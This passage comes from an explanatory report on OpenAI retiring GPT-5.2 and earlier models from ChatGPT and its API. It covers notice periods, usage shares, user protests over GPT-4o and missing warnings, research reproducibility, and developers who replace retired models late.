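Vaughan's date is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI's list gives that date only for the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, and Vaughan's own timeline chart shows only `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` on that day. After a notice on 8 May, OpenAI would also have had to keep a generally available model until at least 8 November. A developer's summary in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, from 4 August, lists `gpt-5.2` and `gpt-5.2-pro` among the models without a shutdown date. OpenAI's September price list still included both, a month after the supposed shutdown.

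If OpenAI announced the deprecation of `gpt-5.2` on 4 August, the day after that copy of its list, six months' notice would run until 4 February 2027. The model should therefore stay in the API at least until then, unless OpenAI changes its policy or invokes the exception for safety and legal reasons.

A former ChatGPT subscriber could keep using GPT-5.2 Thinking through the API. At GPT-5.2's rates, the $20 monthly price of Plus would pay for about 440 requests like the earlier example, each with a 10,000-token report and 2,000 tokens of output. The subscriber would need separate software and would not have ChatGPT's memory, saved chats and other features.

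OpenAI does not always retire a model from ChatGPT first. It shut down GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025 but kept it in ChatGPT until 26 June 2026, almost a year longer. When OpenAI announced the ChatGPT retirement, it wrote that there were no changes to the API, where GPT-4.5 was already unavailable.

GPT-5 is the closest precedent for how long GPT-5.2 might last in the API. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired its Instant and Thinking versions from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. On 11 June, it told developers that GPT-5 would leave the API on 11 December, about 16 months after its release. If GPT-5.2 lasts as long, it will remain in the API until mid-April 2027, though one earlier model is only a rough guide.

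## Why older models are withdrawn and what users report

OpenAI argues for withdrawing older models because few people still choose them and running them takes computing capacity from newer ones. On 28 May 2026, about two weeks before GPT-5.2 left ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5, citing their limited use and its wish to "better serve our newer, most capable models".

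Even a rarely used model takes up capacity because OpenAI has to keep copies loaded on servers, and a server waiting for GPT-5.2 requests can't handle GPT-5.5 requests at the same time. An old model can also keep an old feature available. When OpenAI dropped canvas from GPT-5.5 in May, paying users could still open canvas with a legacy model until OpenAI retired those models too.

### How many people still used them

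The best-known usage figures are for GPT-5.2 in Codex and GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and they measure different things.

| Model | Share | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Under 1% | "Production usage", apparently in Codex | June 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | Users who chose the model each day | January 2026 |

The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Vaughan, who attributes it to OpenAI's announcement about Codex. "Production usage" could mean requests, tokens or people. The difference matters because one programmer running an agent overnight may use more tokens than hundreds of people asking quick questions.

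GPT-5.2's low share of Codex use is also weak evidence about its use in ChatGPT. By June, programmers had several newer models, including one built for their work, while people who used GPT-5.2 for fiction or personal conversation had other reasons to stay with it. Complaints about the Codex removal fit the low figure, because nearly everyone in the OpenAI forum thread about it wanted GPT-5.3-Codex back and hardly anyone mentioned GPT-5.2.

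The GPT-4o figure is easier to trace, because OpenAI (2026) published it on 29 January when it announced the model's retirement. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and 0.1% of every 100 million is 100,000.

OpenAI did not specify whether its "users" included people on the Free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If it included them, and one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

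Usage also depends on how prominently ChatGPT offers a model. Legacy models were in a secondary menu, so some subscribers who would have preferred one may not have known it was there. And usage share doesn't measure how disruptive it is for users to lose a model. Someone who opened GPT-5.2 once a week to continue a novel would barely change the figure, but might have to rewrite months of instructions for its replacement.

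Codex users also objected because OpenAI was still running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the API. One user accused the company of using "fleet simplification" as an excuse to make people pay by the token. The objection has some merit, because OpenAI could not switch off the last GPT-5.2 servers while API customers needed them, and if the model had under 1% of usage, removing it from subscriptions probably freed little capacity. However, API customers pay for everything they use, while a subscriber's heavy use costs OpenAI more without bringing in more money. That gives the company a financial reason to treat the two groups differently, although it has not said this was its motive.

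### Plus subscribers who lost GPT-5.2

In June, a Plus subscriber reported in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice* that the model had disappeared from new chats and existing conversations, with no warning inside ChatGPT. A second Plus subscriber replied that it was missing from the iPhone app and the web too.

The API's 10 August shutdown date had confused the first subscriber, who suspected that it might not apply to ChatGPT. Another forum member then pointed to an OpenAI help page that promised 90 days of access, until July. According to the page, the model should still have been available, so people in the thread suspected a fault in the new model picker and recommended contacting support, although the retirement was planned.

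The subscriber already used GPT-5.5 for work but found it "a bit superficial" in personal conversation. They wrote that its jokes were often flat and that it described emotions from the outside, whereas GPT-5.2 had helped resolve some conflicts in a few lines. They did not say whether they meant GPT-5.2 Instant or Thinking. Another member considered GPT-5.5 the closest model to GPT-5.2 and suggested changing its tone with custom instructions.

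These posts establish that some paying users lost the model without realising it was about to be withdrawn. They can't show how common this was, because people who had read the announcement or didn't care had little reason to post.

They are even weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse. In an earlier thread, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, users had complained that GPT-5.2 itself was an inferior replacement. One person there, comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.3, said they had to keep reminding the model that a story was fiction. Users may get used to each model and adapt their instructions to it, so that any successor seems worse at first. The models may also really differ in ways that matter for fiction and personal talk. To separate the two explanations, people would have to compare the models without knowing which one they were using.

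### The request for a warning inside ChatGPT

The Plus subscriber wanted a notice in the model picker or the affected conversations, and did not ask OpenAI to keep old models forever. They thought even 24 hours' notice would have let people finish a conversation and save what they needed. They conceded that the release notes might have mentioned the retirement, but they had learned of it only afterwards, from another forum member. In the Codex thread, a user who avoids social media asked OpenAI to announce such changes by e-mail.

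OpenAI had announced the retirement of GPT-5.2 Thinking three months earlier, in the GPT-5.4 launch post. In its January post about GPT-4o, it had promised that "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when". But OpenAI gave two conflicting end dates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and both proved wrong, so even a subscriber who read every page could not have known when the model would be retired.

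OpenAI replied directly in a later thread, *In-product advance notice before model retirement*. In it, Olesia complained that GPT-5.3 had disappeared from the picker a few hours after they had last used it. This was almost certainly GPT-5.3 Instant, since there was no Thinking version. Olesia reported that OpenAI had warned GPT-5.4 users before removing that model, and asked why GPT-5.3 users got no such warning.

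Olesia also mentions raising the same problem about GPT-5.2, so the June thread and the later one appear to come from the same person and shouldn't count as two independent complaints.

An OpenAI representative, signing as AJ, replied that the company had given advance notifications for some model changes but could not confirm whether it would add them for future retirements. AJ referred Olesia to the release notes but acknowledged that they might not fully meet the request. If Olesia is right about GPT-5.4, OpenAI already has a way to warn people inside ChatGPT, and AJ did not explain why the company had not used it for GPT-5.3.

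### GPT-4o and the protest over its removal

OpenAI had reversed a removal once before. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. After protests, OpenAI restored the model within days. It later explained that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

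OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. It cited low usage and the improvements it had made to the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to GPT-4o's users. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* adds that OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not list among its reasons. A subscriber who moved to GPT-5.2 that day had to move again 119 days later.

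*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and some described both.

Lai also found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice over models used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The rate was 51.6% among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. Lai found no clear link between loss of choice and the language of grief or attachment. The link with rights is a correlation within posts, and people who write about lost choice may be more inclined to write about rights anyway. It fits the June thread, where users complained more about the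 lack of warning than about the retirement itself.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common was trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, in 37% of those posts, and 28% argued that no other model was an adequate replacement. Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a specific demand:

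| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o should stay or return | 42.1% |
| OpenAI should stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour | 20.9% |
| Users should control which model they use | 19.8% |
| OpenAI should give fair notice, time to move or an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| OpenAI should preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 3.5% |
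| OpenAI should pay compensation or offer other redress | 1.1% |

A post could contain more than one demand. The shares are provisional because Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has not yet checked its classification of demands. Wu has checked only its classification of reasons, on a sample of 200.

Both studies sampled people who joined a protest, so neither can show what share of GPT-4o's users objected. Their percentages don't apply to GPT-5.2 either. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to Wu, while GPT-5.2 Thinking was the main reasoning model for only 84 days, which gave people less time to form habits around it.

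### Research that no one can repeat

Retiring a model can also make a scientific result impossible to check. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a 2026 paper on closed models, argues that research on such a model expires when the model is retired. With an open-weight model, researchers can download a fixed version and keep running it.

The risk to reproducibility affects a large share of medical research that uses language models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years after it. Only 2.9% were of models already retired at publication. However, a third of the 172 papers that mentioned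 Claude Sonnet 3.5 were published after Anthropic retired it.

Those figures probably understate the problem for studies that used ChatGPT itself. Wolfrath and colleagues list GPT-4o as active because it was still in the API, although ChatGPT users had lost it in February. ChatGPT users also lost GPT-5.2 in June while it stayed in the API, so researchers could repeat an experiment with it only if they had used the API.

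Retiring a model can prevent researchers from replicating studies that used it, but missing code and data can stop a replication even while the model is available. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) selected 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published materials. Only five were complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce any of these, though two seemed partly reproducible. A changed model is one possible cause, but language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs.

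Models can disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports measurements taken between 30 May and 11 June and a second check on 17 August, when ten of the fifteen models it named were gone.

A model may change while it remains available. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects users' results without a public record tied to a named version and date. The paper scores nine companies on disclosure. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, but none of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one the company had tested. One person did the scoring, and the scores measure what companies disclose, not how often they make silent updates.

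OpenAI cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking times in January but did not explain the change until 4 February. A researcher who tested the model in ChatGPT in the meantime could have attributed the effect of shorter thinking times to the model itself.

### Software built on a retired model

A newer model can be better on average and still fail at a job its predecessor did well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports such failures on individual questions even where average accuracy rose, and finds no single warning sign that predicted them across tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports severe performance losses after some major version changes when models judged whether search results were relevant, though the size of the loss depended heavily on the prompt. Going back to the older model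 after a successful upgrade could cause even larger losses, so keeping old models available would not help everyone.

Developers often switch from retired models late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for irrelevant results, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the replacements after the shutdown date, or 66% for OpenAI alone.

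Products did not always break when their model was replaced late. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of late replacements were repairs to working products and 45% were planned changes that did not mention a failure. Some failures were hard to notice. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code hid the error from the missing model.

Kim found that longer notice went with fewer late replacements, but the results for OpenAI's products vary widely:

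| OpenAI model or service | Days of notice | Replacements after shutdown, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |
| `gpt-4o-realtime-preview` | 234 | 71% |
| `gpt-4-vision-preview` | 183 | 97% |
| `o1-mini` | 182 | 79% |
| `gpt-4-turbo-preview` | 181 | 59% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 81% |

With about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of replacements were late. The share was far lower for the Assistants API, which had a year's notice, but developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan earlier. Many developers may therefore switch late from `gpt-5.2`, for which OpenAI guarantees six months' notice. The study misses abandoned projects and developers who didn't name the old model when they recorded the change.

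Only 8% of the replacements were switches to another company's model. Kim's result suggests that developers, at least, seldom switch companies when a model is retired, although several people in the Codex thread threatened to leave for Claude.

Some developers learned of a retirement only when their software returned an error. Kim notes that an e-mail can go to a contractor who set up the account and no longer works on the product, and recommends putting a warning in the API's responses. *OpenAI*, a customer notice about the August shutdown from the automation company Make, describes a similar solution, which is close to what the Plus subscriber had wanted from ChatGPT. Make labelled `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` "(deprecated)" inside its own product, stopped customers from choosing it for new workflows and told them that existing workflows that used it would fail after 10 August.
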